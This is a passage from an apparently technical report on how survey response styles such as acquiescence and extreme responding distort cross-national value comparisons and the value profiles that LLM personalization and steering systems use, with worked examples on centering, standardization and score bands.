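Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the 21-item values scale of the European Social Survey in *Bringing Values Back In*, using data from 39,596 people in 20 countries. With only two or three items per value, they could not separate all ten values, so they merged three neighboring pairs, such as power and achievement, leaving seven. They also let four items count toward more than one value. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and about .90 is acceptable, the model then scored .91 when only the structure had to match across countries, .91 with equal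 loadings, and .82 with equal intercepts. Europeans therefore seem to understand the items in much the same way, but the averages of all seven values are not comparable across all 20 countries.

Intercepts often differ between countries. De Beuckelaer, Lievens and Swinnen (2007), in *Measurement equivalence in the conduct of a global organizational survey*, tested questions about the work climate on 31,315 employees in 25 countries. The factor structure and loadings were the same in all the countries, but the intercepts were the same only among the English-speaking ones. Similar cultural values did not predict which regions would be comparable, but sharing a language reduced the bias.

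Response styles alone can cause such failures. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* (Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues, 2017) started from a real survey with four items about confidence in mathematics. About 20 percent of the American students had used only the end points, and more than 10 percent of those in Hong Kong had used only the middle categories. The researchers simulated two groups for whom the items worked identically, then moved some of one group's answers to the ends of the scale and some of the other's toward the middle. Fit got substantially worse and the estimated loadings became biased, although both groups still understood the questions the same way.

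Countries can also pass the test when they do differ in acquiescence. De Beuckelaer and colleagues take equal intercepts as a sign that countries probably don't differ in acquiescence, but that is true only if acquiescence affects some items more than others. If everyone in one country adds half a point to every answer, and all loadings are 1, every intercept there rises by 0.5. The model fits just as well if it keeps the intercepts equal and makes the country's average on each value 0.5 higher. The shift then passes the test and counts as a difference in values, which is the same problem as with Mara and Jonas, but between countries.

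A difference in how readily people agree could change some comparisons between Spain and Denmark. Davidov and colleagues judged the two countries comparable after letting five intercepts differ. Spaniards scored higher on security (by 0.91), power and achievement (0.42), universalism and benevolence (0.12), and conformity and tradition (0.10). Danes scored higher on hedonism (0.40) and self-direction (0.11), and the two countries did not differ on stimulation. If Spaniards also tend to agree more, as southern Europeans did in Harzing's data, a shift of 0.15 would reverse the differences on universalism and benevolence and on conformity and tradition, but Spaniards would still score higher on security.

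The way people fill in the questionnaire can also differ between countries. Most respondents in the European survey answered with an interviewer present, but almost everyone in Finland and Sweden returned the values questions by mail. People tend to agree more when an interviewer is present, so part of a gap between Sweden and Greece could come from this difference in method.

### The dispute over failed invariance

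The World Values Survey, which covers many more countries, has a similar problem. Alemán and Woods (2016) found its main value orientations comparable only among a limited group of rich Western democracies. Christian Welzel, who developed several of these orientations with Ronald Inglehart, and his colleagues replied in 2021 that researchers overstate the problem. They argue that an index can be defined as a combination of attitudes, as a price index combines goods, so its parts need not correlate equally strongly in every country. They also argue that where nearly everyone answers near one end of the scale, answers vary little, which weakens correlations for purely arithmetical reasons. They would judge an index by whether its country averages predict what they should, such as democratic institutions.

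Meuleman, Davidov, Schmidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that statistical models for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of a scale, and that checking an index against outside facts assumes its scores are comparable. The second point looks strong, because if agreeing too readily is more common in poorer countries, an index with that bias could predict wealth and democracy rather well. Still, Welzel's group is right that a failed test reveals little about the size of the error, because with tens of thousands of respondents even small differences in intercepts will show up.

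Their defense doesn't help much with personalization, even if it is correct, because it concerns national averages. A country can be placed correctly relative to other countries while the scores of individual people in it are wrong.

### One scoring rule or national norms

Suppose a system treats tradition as important to any user who scores at least 5. In each of two hypothetical countries, the true importance of tradition averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1, but people in the second country add half a point to their answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, the system will tailor its replies to tradition for 21 percent of users in the first country and 38 percent in the second.

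National norms are one way to correct for differences in scale use. The system subtracts the average for the user's country from each score and divides by the spread in that country, so 21 percent of users pass in both countries. But it would make the same adjustment if people in the second country really did care more about tradition. Applied to Spain and Denmark, national norms would remove the whole 0.91 difference in security, whatever its source.

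Norms based on one question format may also be wrong for another. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) found, in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, that country differences in response style are not stable across formats. A system would need separate norms for each language, and its designers would have to decide which norms to apply to a Malaysian of Chinese descent or someone who moved from Tokyo to Toronto at twenty. Even then, the norms would correct only the part of response style that people in the same country share. In the data from Chen and colleagues, at least 90 percent of the variation in midpoint and end-point use was between students in the same country.

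Norms for each value can also change which of a user's values ranks first. A user in a country where security averages 5.2 and hedonism 3.8 might score 5.5 on security and 4.5 on hedonism. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.3 for security and 0.7 for hedonism, so a system that follows the top value will give advice about enjoying life to someone who rated security a point higher. The software is then comparing the user only with other people in their country, which is the reference-group effect with *w* set to 1.

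## How scale use reaches the model's behavior

If a response style raises a user's security score by half a point, the model's advice may reverse or stay the same, depending on how the software uses the score. Some systems use only the order of the values. Others sort the scores into bands, multiply them by other numbers, or use them to set how strongly to steer the model. A shift, a stretch and a bend in the scores affect these operations differently. A bend is any uneven spacing of the answer categories, such as giving a 6 to everything from "fairly important" upward.

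### From 57 answers to two target values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took value profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 people in the United States. The software centers each person's 19 scores, so a positive score *u* means the person rates that value above their own average.

When the user asks a question, a language model rates each value's relevance *r* to it as 0 (irrelevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 1 (central). The software computes *u* × *r* for every value and takes the two highest products as targets. If no value is relevant, as with most factual questions, the user gets an ordinary reply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two targets because steering toward more tended to weaken each one and make the text less coherent.

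One example in the paper is a user who has been offered a funded six-month residency to document street vendors. Accepting it would mean leaving three older neighbors who rely on the user for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins. The paper describes this user's values in words, and the numbers below are invented to match that description.

| Value | Score *u* | Relevance *r* | Product |
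|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | +1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Achievement | +1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Freedom of action | +1.1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Dependability | +0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Caring for close others | 0.0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Wealth has the highest score but is only partly relevant, so the targets are achievement and freedom, as in the paper. The model without a profile and the model given only the user's demographics both advised this user to stay home. Every version that used the value profile recommended the residency. In a case like this, replacing one target with dependability could plausibly change the recommendation.

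Once the software has chosen the targets, it ignores the size of the scores. The prompt tells the model that the user "STRONGLY values" the two targets, whether their scores are +0.2 or +2. Activation steering uses the same strength for everyone. Beyond this, the software uses the profile only to list up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities in the prompt.

This makes the system resistant to the simplest differences in scale use. Centering removes a shift in the answers. Stretching the answers by a factor of 1.5 multiplies every product by 1.5, so the same two still rank highest and every negative score stays negative.

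Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this method with a prompt that describes the whole profile. That prompt sorts the 19 scores into five bands:

| Score | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | Strongly prioritize |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Moderately prioritize |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Near average |
| −1.0 to −0.5 | Lower priority |
| −1.0 or below | Much lower priority |

### How closely the replies followed the profiles

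The researchers tested 152 of the 959 profiles on 132 written dilemmas, which gave 20,064 replies for each personalized method. A language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Another model judged the logic of each reply on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model:

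| Method | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | .131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | .133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in five bands | .292 | 3.64 |
| Two targets in the prompt | .372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | .336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and two targets in the prompt | .478 | 3.16 |
| Add-on weights | .377 | 3.70 |
| Add-on weights and two targets in the prompt | .522 | 3.41 |

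Naming two targets also worked better than describing the full profile when tested on two other models (.541 versus .399 on Qwen3-8B, and .354 versus .214 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The method worked less well for people whose top value concerned their own status or resources. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that such values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If they are right, a scoring error that moves a user's targets toward caring may affect the reply more than an equally large error toward power.

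Removing the lower-priority clause also lowered the rank correlation, from .363 to .295, in a separate comparison with 10,032 replies per version. A value wrongly listed as lower priority may therefore lose weight in the reply.

Human readers noticed a smaller difference. In one study, 51 participants rated the target values 0.19 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 6, in replies from the two-target prompt than in replies without personalization. Their ratings of other values hardly changed. A wrong target in the prompt would probably also have a modest effect on the average reply, though it could still change a close decision. The study did not include the stronger methods.

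These experiments measured how well replies follow a given profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not vary anyone's scale use, so the effects of shifts, stretches and bends on their system have to be worked out from its rules.

### Values below the user's average

Taken literally, the product rule ranks irrelevant values above relevant ones with negative scores. Suppose a question involves only achievement, with a score of +0.5, and tradition, with a score of −0.3, and both are fully relevant. Their products are +0.5 and −0.3, while the other 17 values have a product of 0 because they are irrelevant. The rule would pick achievement first and then one of the 17 irrelevant values, ahead of tradition.

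Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe the targets as values relevant to the question, so their software may remove irrelevant values first. The printed formula doesn't include this step. If the software does remove them, tradition becomes the second target. The prompt would then describe the user as strongly valuing tradition, even though they rated it below their own average and it would also qualify for the list of lower priorities.

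Relevance also has the opposite effect when scores are negative, because lower relevance raises the product. A partly relevant value with a score of −0.6 has a product of −0.3, which is higher than the −0.4 of a fully relevant value with a score of −0.4. The software would therefore rank first the value that the user cares about less and that is less relevant to the question.

A shift or a stretch cannot change whether a centered score is negative, but a bend can. Suppose someone rates caring 5, freedom 5, security 4, tradition 3 and wealth 2. The mean is 3.8, so security scores +0.2. A second person has the same opinions but gives a 6 where the first gives a 5, so their mean is 4.2 and security scores −0.2. Although both people rated security 4, it can become a target for the first person and be listed as a lower priority for the second.

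### Bands and the top two

A stretch changes the five-band prompt even after centering. In the next table, the first column gives an invented user's scores, and the other two show the same opinions with the ratings spread out or squeezed together around the mean.

| Value | Original score | Stretched by 1.5 | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of action | +0.8, moderately prioritize | +1.2, strongly prioritize | +0.4, near average |
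| Caring for close others | +0.4, near average | +0.6, moderately prioritize | +0.2, near average |
| Security | 0, near average | 0, near average | 0, near average |
| Tradition | −0.4, near average | −0.6, lower priority | −0.2, near average |
| Wealth | −0.8, lower priority | −1.2, much lower priority | −0.4, near average |

The original scores fall into three bands, the stretched ones fill all five, and the halved ones are all "near average". The halved profile therefore gives the model no information about what this user prefers. Since the software shuffles the values within each band, the model cannot recover their order from the list. Freedom and caring are the two highest values in all three cases, so the two-target method would treat the three users alike.

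Dividing each user's scores by their spread would cancel the stretch. The paper calls the scores "normalized" and "mean-centered" but doesn't mention such a division. It wouldn't affect the two-target method, because it changes neither the order nor the signs of a person's scores, but it could change the bands a lot. In the example, the standard deviation of the original scores is about 0.57, so all three profiles would become +1.4, +0.7, 0, −0.7 and −1.4 and fill all five bands. However, someone who really cares about the five values almost equally would then also appear to have strong priorities.

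The band method thus has to treat differences in spread as differences in either values or scale use. The two-target method avoids this choice by ignoring spread, but it therefore describes a person with one slight preference in the same words as a person with one very strong preference.

### Products with raw scores

A uniform shift in a user's answers doesn't affect the two-target method only because the method centers the scores before multiplying them. Suppose the software used raw averages instead, and a user averaged 5.0 on a partly relevant value and 2.4 on a fully relevant one. The first value would score higher, with 5.0 × 0.5 = 2.5 against 2.4 × 1 = 2.4. If the same user habitually answered 0.8 higher, the second value would score higher, with 3.2 × 1 = 3.2 against 5.8 × 0.5 = 2.9.

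The extra 0.8 doesn't change the order of the user's two ratings, but it counts in full for the fully relevant value and only by half for the other. A tendency to agree therefore favors whichever value is most relevant to the question. Centering prevents this by removing the 0.8 before the ratings are multiplied by relevance, whether or not the 0.8 was an artifact.

A feed-ranking system has the same problem with sums of products. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), also co-written by Jahanbakhsh, a language model labels each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. The software multiplies each label by the user's weight for that value and ranks the posts by the sum of the products. In the first study, the weight was 1 for one of the user's top questionnaire values and 0 for the others, so a shift or stretch in the answers would not have mattered. The 141 participants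 could tell the resulting feed from the normal Twitter feed in 76 percent of trials.

In the second study, people set the weights themselves with sliders from −1 to 1, which are another kind of rating scale. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 0.5 and security and tradition 0.1 each. A post with a label of 6 for caring and 0 for everything else gets 3.0 points, and a post with a 3 for all three values gets 2.1. If a habit of rating high leads the user to set every slider 0.4 higher than this, the totals become 5.4 and 5.7. The user then sees more posts that express many values, without having asked for them. Centering the weights would remove the effect of the habit, but zero on these sliders means that the user wants neither more nor less of a value, so centering could turn a wish to see more of something into an instruction to show less of it.

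### Ties that no later step can undo

Jonas, the invented respondent with the high and narrow answers, gave three values a 6. They stay tied after centering, at +0.6 each, and dividing by his spread makes them +0.75 each. If all three are fully relevant to a question, their products are tied too.

Relevance labels can break the tie, but the result then depends entirely on the question. If caring and security are fully relevant and freedom is only partly relevant, the software picks caring and security, even though Jonas cares more about freedom than security.

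Ties are common even without a ceiling. The questionnaire covers 19 values and scores each as the average of three answers from 1 to 6. Only 16 different scores are possible, so every complete profile contains some ties. Response styles make ties more common. Someone who answers only with 5s and 6s, or only with the two end points, has four possible scores, so at least five values must share one.

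Such ties matter only when they fall at the boundary between second and third place and the values are equally relevant. A system could detect this and ask the user to choose between the tied values.

### Which operations survive a change in scale use

The table below shows whether each operation gives the same result after a change in scale use. A shift or stretch here affects all of a person's ratings alike and pushes none of them past an end of the scale or across a rounding boundary. The last column covers uneven spacing and ceilings.

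| Operation | Scores used | Shift | Stretch | Bend or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the values | Any | Same | Same | Can change |
| Choosing the top two | Any | Same | Same | Can change |
| Listing values below the person's mean | Centered | Same | Same | Can change |
| Sorting into fixed bands | Raw | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Sorting into fixed bands | Centered | Same | Can change | Can change |
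| Sorting into fixed bands | Centered and divided by spread | Same | Same | Can change |
| Ranking products with relevance | Raw | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Ranking products with relevance | Centered | Same | Same | Can change |
| Measuring the distance between two people | Raw | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Measuring the distance between two people | Centered | Same | Can change | Can change |
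| Measuring the distance between two people | Centered and divided by spread | Same | Same | Can change |
| Setting steering strength in proportion to the score | Centered | Same | Can change | Can change |

These entries all follow from arithmetic rather than experiments, so they don't show how often a real user's reply would change. A bend can change even a simple ranking, as when a preference for the end points put tradition ahead of achievement in the earlier example. A habit that differs from value to value, such as judging oneself against one's compatriots, can change the result of every operation in the table.

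Distances matter when a system looks for similar or very different users. Mara and Jonas have the same true priorities, but Jonas's stretch is 0.6, so their centered profiles are about 1.2 points apart even before rounding. Two people with identical scale use would be that far apart if they agreed on four values and differed by 1.2 points on the fifth.

### Steering in proportion to the score

A system that steers harder toward values with higher scores would pass a user's stretch on to the model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a fixed strength, but other systems, such as *VALUEFLOW* (2026), steer a model toward a chosen value at a chosen intensity. If a developer set that intensity from centered questionnaire scores, a user with a stretch of 1.5 would get 1.5 times the intensity of a user with the same opinions and a stretch of 1.

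Experiments suggest that changing the steering strength could affect a model's behavior, though not always as intended. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), stronger steering toward extraversion made a model choose steadily more extraverted statements about itself. The effect disappeared when the prompt described an extraverted character, because the model then followed the description at every steering strength. A system that both describes the user in the prompt and steers in proportion to the user's scores might therefore hide part of the stretch in those scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that steering and prompting together worked better than either alone, but in their system both targeted the same values.

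Stronger steering can also weaken the expression of a trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of a trait generally peaked at a moderate strength and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the text fell steadily. Someone with an extreme response style could therefore get replies that are harder to read and express their values less clearly than the replies given to someone with milder answers. This is an inference from two separate findings, because none of these experiments set the strength from a person's questionnaire scores.

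### Test users with unusually varied answers

Researchers often want test users with very different profiles, and one way to find them is to look at how much each person's answers vary. But answers may vary a lot because of either strong priorities or a stretch. In the shift-and-stretch model, a stretch of 1.5 multiplies the variance from the person's true priorities by 2.25.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted both peaked profiles, with a few values far above the rest, and flat ones. They described each of the 959 people by 19 value scores and the variance of those scores, and gave the variance a weight of 3. They then grouped people by top value and picked eight from each group who were as far as possible from those already selected. The weight would have had no effect if they applied it before putting all 20 numbers on a common scale. If they applied it afterward, a difference of one standard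 deviation in variance adds nine times as much to the squared distance as the same difference in any single value. The 152 test users therefore probably include more people with unusual scale use than a random sample would.

For someone with a flat profile, the five-band prompt labels nearly everything "near average" and conveys little, while the two-target prompt works as usual. Some of the two-target prompt's advantage may therefore come from having many such people in the test. Peaked profiles would have the opposite effect. The paper reports results by top value, not by variance, so the size of the effect is unclear. Comparing the two prompts on a random sample of the 959 people would show whether it matters.

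Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) also selected for varied answers in *EVALUESTEER*, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the reply that suits a particular user. They started with about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and, for each of 18 combinations of values, such as religious and materialist, kept the one person with the most diverse answers. They describe diversity in terms of both entropy and variance. Variance is highest for people who use both ends of the scale, while entropy is highest for people who use all the categories equally often, which random clicking also tends to produce. Selecting on either measure can therefore favor people for how they answer as well as for what they think.

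Ghate and colleagues print a sample profile that shows what such a selection can produce. This person has confidence in all 21 institutions listed, from labor unions and the press to the World Bank. They also agree with all eight statements about immigration, four favorable and four unfavorable, and would not want any of nine groups as neighbors, including immigrants and people who speak a different language. Someone could sincerely hold all these views, since immigration can both fill jobs and increase crime. But long runs of the same answer are also typical of acquiescence and patterned carelessness, and one profile is not enough to judge the other 17.

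To build a profile, Ghate and colleagues turn each answer into a sentence such as "I have confidence in the police". Most of these sentences give the direction of an answer but not its intensity, so strong and mild answers on the same side look alike. This removes much of the effect of an extreme response style but, like merging the categories on each side of a midpoint, doesn't correct for acquiescence. The benchmark then treats the sentences as the truth about the user and counts a reward model as wrong if it picks a reply that doesn't fit them.

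With the full profile of about 200 sentences, the best model picked the right reply about 75 percent of the time. With only the relevant sentences, accuracy was above 99 percent, but the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 could judge perfectly from those sentences. They conclude that reward models have trouble finding the relevant part of a profile. Contradictory sentences could make this harder, and comparing consistent profiles with inconsistent ones would show by how much.

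### Survey ratings as training data

Developers can also train a model on the ratings themselves, without first turning them into a profile. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten original values and had three small open models rate each one from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a copy of the model, using only the statements and numerical ratings, to give the lowest rating, 1, to every statement about that value and keep its original ratings for the rest.

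To test whether the numbers affected anything besides survey answers, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just paid off their debts refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. The researchers scored how far each model's judgments moved in the expected direction, compared with a copy trained on unchanged ratings. The average gains were 5, 11 and 19 percent for the three models. The effect varied widely between values, from 61 percent for security in one model to slightly below zero for conformity in all three.

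So ratings used as training data can change how a model judges everyday conflicts. But these ratings came from the models and the researchers, and the change was as large as the scale allowed. With human ratings, differences in how people use the scale would enter the training data unchanged. Mara's 2 and Jonas's 4 for wealth would be different training targets, although the two care about wealth equally. It is not yet known whether a difference of one or two points would also affect a model's judgments.

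Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models to predict how people respond to surveys. The training data was 100,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries, each paired with a short description of the respondent. Training raised the most accurate model's share of exactly correct predictions from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 percent.

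This training made the model's predictions more accurate but less varied. On average, the standard deviation of its predictions within a country fell from 64 percent of the human figure to 50 percent. It was 11 percent for Nigeria and 70 to 87 percent for the rich Western countries. Making the model's sampling more random barely helped.

These figures do not separate opinions from scale use, but how the model learns suggests what happens to each. The descriptions give a person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, but not how the person uses a rating scale, so the model's best guess is the answer that people with similar descriptions usually give. If most people in a country avoid the end points, the model will learn to avoid them too when it answers for someone from that country. It cannot learn that a particular respondent favors the end points, so its answers miss that habit,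 along with any opinion the description doesn't reveal.

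## Subtracting a person's average rating

Ipsatization means rescoring a person's ratings relative to that person's own other ratings. The commonest kind is centering, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system uses. Within-person standardization goes one step further and also divides by the spread of the person's ratings. For a person who rates *k* values:

centered score = rating − mean of the person's *k* ratings

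standardized score = centered score ÷ standard deviation of the person's *k* ratings

Mara's five ratings from the first example have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

| Value | Mara's rating | Centered | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for close others | 6 | +2 | +1.41 |
| Freedom of action | 5 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Personal security | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 3 | −1 | −0.71 |
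| Wealth | 2 | −2 | −1.41 |

The centered scores are still in points on the rating scale. The standardized scores are in units of the spread of Mara's ratings, so +1.41 is high only compared with Mara's other ratings.

### Schwartz's reason for centering

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which proposed the values scale of the European Social Survey, Schwartz argues that almost every action serves some values and works against others. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it means giving up some pleasure, independence and excitement. What a person does therefore depends on the trade-off among these values, so a questionnaire should measure how important each one is relative to the rest. If one person rates every value a point higher than another person does, their trade-offs are the same.

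Schwartz most often uses a related correction that treats the mean rating as a covariate. The researcher estimates from a whole sample how much each value's score tends to rise when people's mean rating rises by one point, then removes that amount. Unlike centering, which removes a full point from every value, this method removes more from some values than from others. It needs data from other people, so an AI system with a single user would have to use estimates from a published sample.

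Schwartz advises against standardization because it multiplies the error in individual answers and treats differences in spread as noise, although some people may distinguish more sharply among their values than others do. Schwartz therefore treats a high average as a response habit but a wide spread as part of a person's opinion. This distinction is questionable because, in the slider experiments by Benjamin and colleagues, people differed in both shift and stretch even on questions with one right answer, and stretch was more lasting than shift.

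### What centering removes

In the shift-and-stretch model, a rating is *a* + *b* × *v* + *e*. The person's mean rating is *a* + *b* × *v̄* + *ē*, where *v̄* is the average true importance of all the person's values and *ē* is the average noise. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

centered score = *b* × (*v* − *v̄*) + (*e* − *ē*)

Subtracting the average removes the shift *a*, however large it is, but not the stretch *b*. Before rounding, Jonas's rating for caring is 1.06 points above his average, while someone with the same values, no shift and a stretch of 1 would be 1.76 points above theirs. Standardization gives both +1.32 because it also removes the stretch.

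The shift cancels only if every answer can move by the same amount. If Mara answered one category higher throughout, the 6 for caring would stay a 6, and the ratings would be 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. After centering, caring drops from +2 to +1.2, each of the other values gains 0.2, and caring and freedom are tied. Ratings for caring are close to the top of the scale on average, so many users probably can't rate it any higher.

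Centering also removes *v̄*, which is not a habit. A person who answers 5 ("like me") to every portrait gets the same profile of zeros as a person who answers 2 ("not like me") to every portrait. *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* (Moeller, 2015) makes this objection about questionnaires on interests. Some people really are interested in many things and say so, and a correction for acquiescence treats them like people who agree with everything out of habit.

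The loss matters when software puts the scores back into words. Suppose someone gives a 2 to every portrait about freedom and security and a 1 to all the others. After centering, freedom and security are the only values with positive scores. If both are relevant to a question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt to the model will include the statement that this person "STRONGLY values" them, even though the person answered "not like me" to each of those portraits.

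### Scores that have to sum to zero

A person's centered scores always sum to zero, because subtracting the mean from every rating removes the ratings' total, so one centered score can't rise unless another falls. If a user raises one of 19 value scores by a point and leaves the rest unchanged, its centered score goes up by 18/19 of a point and each of the others goes down by 1/19. With four scores, each of the others goes down by a quarter of a point.

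This creates negative correlations between values that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose *k* values are uncorrelated and each has variance *s*² across people. The centered scores then have

variance = *s*² × (1 − 1/*k*)

covariance of any two = −*s*²/*k*

and dividing the second by the first gives a correlation of −1/(*k* − 1). That is −1 for two values, −.33 for four, −.11 for ten and −.06 for 19. If the values are correlated to begin with, the individual correlations differ, but as long as the centered scores have equal variances their average is still exactly −1/(*k* − 1).

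With 19 values, the effect on any one pair is small, but centering can greatly change a correlation with something outside the questionnaire. Borg and Bardi cite a review of 60 studies in which ratings of power as a value correlated with agreeableness at −.57 when researchers had centered them and at −.25 when they had not. The two figures come from different studies, so centering may not explain the whole gap. Centered ratings also measure how much a person cares about power relative to other things, rather than how much they care about it overall.

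Because a person's centered scores sum to zero, any nine of ten scores determine the tenth, so a regression on all ten cannot separate their effects. *Factor analysis of ipsative data* warns that classical factor analysis cannot be used on such scores for the same reason. GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing people's priorities and correlating single values with other variables, but raw scores for factor analysis and for regressions with several values. The recommendation to use raw scores applies to a developer who trains a model to predict behavior from whole value profiles.

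Centered scores are easy to misread, as a recent experiment shows. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give written advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a third of the Portrait Values Questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. After the conversations, self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the group that only read. The centered score for self-transcendence, which covers the welfare of others, fell, but the raw score had changed by only −0.01 to −0.20, while the average of all the ratings had risen by 0.07 to 0.26. Rahman and colleagues point out that the participants did not report a comparable decline in concern for others. They mostly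 reported caring more about success and status, and much of the fall in the centered self-transcendence score came from subtracting a higher average.

By Schwartz's reasoning, the centered score is still correct, because concern for others did become less important relative to ambition, and relative importance is what should matter in a choice between the two. But an assistant would be wrong to conclude from the score that the user had become less caring.

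### An average of which values?

The zero point of a centered profile also depends on which values the questionnaire asks about. Of Schwartz's 19 values, ten are social (self-transcendence or conservation) and seven are personal (self-enhancement or openness to change), if hedonism is counted under openness, as Rahman and colleagues do. Suppose two people rate everything 4, except that the first gives the ten social values a 5 and the second gives the seven personal values a 5. After each person's average is subtracted, the values rated 5 score about 0.47 for the first person and 0.63 for the second, although both people rated them one point above the rest.

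| | Mean rating | Centered score of the favored values | Centered score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the ten social values | 4.53 | +0.47 | −0.53 |
| Favors the seven personal values | 4.37 | +0.63 | −0.37 |

Both people put their favored values exactly one point above the rest. But in the five-band prompt, the first person's favored values would be labeled "near average" and the second person's "moderately prioritize". The difference comes only from the number of values on each side of the circle. Since Schwartz holds that the circle can be divided in many ways, no single division gives the correct average.

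The European Social Survey has a small version of the same problem. It has three portraits for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. GESIS subtracts the mean of all 21 answers, so universalism counts for more in the average, and the ten centered scores sum only approximately to zero. This changes how far above or below average a person's values seem to be, but not their order.

### Dividing by the spread

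Standardization works worst for people whose ratings hardly differ. Suppose a user rates 56 of the 57 portraits 4 and the other one 5, perhaps because of its wording. One value then scores 4.33 and the other 18 score 4.00. The first value's centered score is +0.32, which is appropriately small. But the standard deviation of the 19 scores is only 0.074, so the value's standardized score is +4.24.

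A standardized score of 4.24 is the highest possible with 19 values (the maximum is the square root of *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of values). A person who gives a 6 to all three portraits for one value and a 1 to everything else gets the same score. In a system that uses standardized scores, a single answer one category higher than the rest would look the same as the strongest possible preference for one value.

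Real profiles are rarely this flat, but the flatter a profile is, the larger the error after standardization. If noise typically moves each value score by 0.3 points, the standardized error is 0.25 for a person whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, and 0.75 for one whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. The second person's top value may well rank first by chance.

A completely flat profile has a standard deviation of zero, so its standardized scores are undefined. Rahman and colleagues had to leave 12 of their 200 participants out of one analysis because all four of their centered group scores were zero on at least one of the three occasions, most likely because they gave every portrait the same rating. Each form had only 19 portraits, so completely flat answers should be less common on the full questionnaire. A system that standardizes still needs a rule for such users.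 It could center the scores without standardizing them when the spread is below some minimum, or treat the user as having no clear priorities.

Centering alone avoids this. If all the values are equally relevant, however, the two-target method would still give the user with one 5 a first target based on a single answer and a second that the software picks from an 18-way tie.

### Is the average style or substance?

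Centering can remove either an error or real information about the person, depending on why people's averages differ. Borg and Bardi studied this in six samples, comparing people's mean ratings in each with their scores on the first principal component.

| Sample | People | Average correlation between values | Correlation of mean rating with first component | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
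| British psychology students | 327 | .39 | .995 | 46% |
| British students of various subjects | 69 | .24 | .978 | 33% |
| British residents | 2,261 | .24 | .994 | 32% |
| American adults | 151 | .20 | .978 | 29% |
| Iranian students | 75 | .16 | .992 | 27% |
| Residents of 29 European countries | 54,673 | .27 | .994 | 34% |

Centering is therefore almost the same as deleting the largest dimension in the data. The near-perfect correlations are to be expected, though, when most values correlate positively. If ten values all correlated at .27, the first component would be exactly the mean rating, and it would account for (1 + 9 × .27) ÷ 10 = 34 percent of the variance, the same as in the European sample. The finding that needs explaining is that people who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too.

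Schwartz, whom Borg and Bardi quote, answers that this common dimension represents scale use or acquiescence and has no substance of its own. Borg and Bardi propose that it partly reflects "value-guidedness", or how much a person lives by values of any kind. They reasoned that people with strong guiding principles should find more meaning in life and so report higher well-being. In the European sample, the mean rating correlated with five items about well-being, from .14 for general health to .24 for feeling positive about oneself. The correlation with having a sense of direction in life was .22. The correlations were only .07 to .11 for religiousness, attending religious services and seeing friends, which Borg and Bardi expected to depend less on value-guidedness.

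Centering made the ratings much less predictive of well-being. Raw ratings of self-direction correlated at .23 with having a sense of direction, and centered ratings at .11. For benevolence, the correlation fell from .19 to .04. Some relationships became stronger. People who rated tradition highly reported slightly worse health, and that correlation went from −.10 to −.22 after centering.

The pattern could reflect value-guidedness, but it could also reflect a habit of choosing favorable answers. All five well-being questions ask for a rating, and once the researcher has reversed the scale, the favorable answer is at the same end as "very much like me." Someone with this habit would therefore score high on both. Two of the five questions are statements to agree or disagree with, and they have two of the three highest correlations, though the question about a sense of direction correlates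 about as strongly without that format. Good mood could also raise both sets of answers. Even if neither habit nor mood contributes to the correlation, .24 means that the average rating and feeling positive about oneself share only about 6 percent of their variance, which leaves most of the variation in average ratings unexplained.

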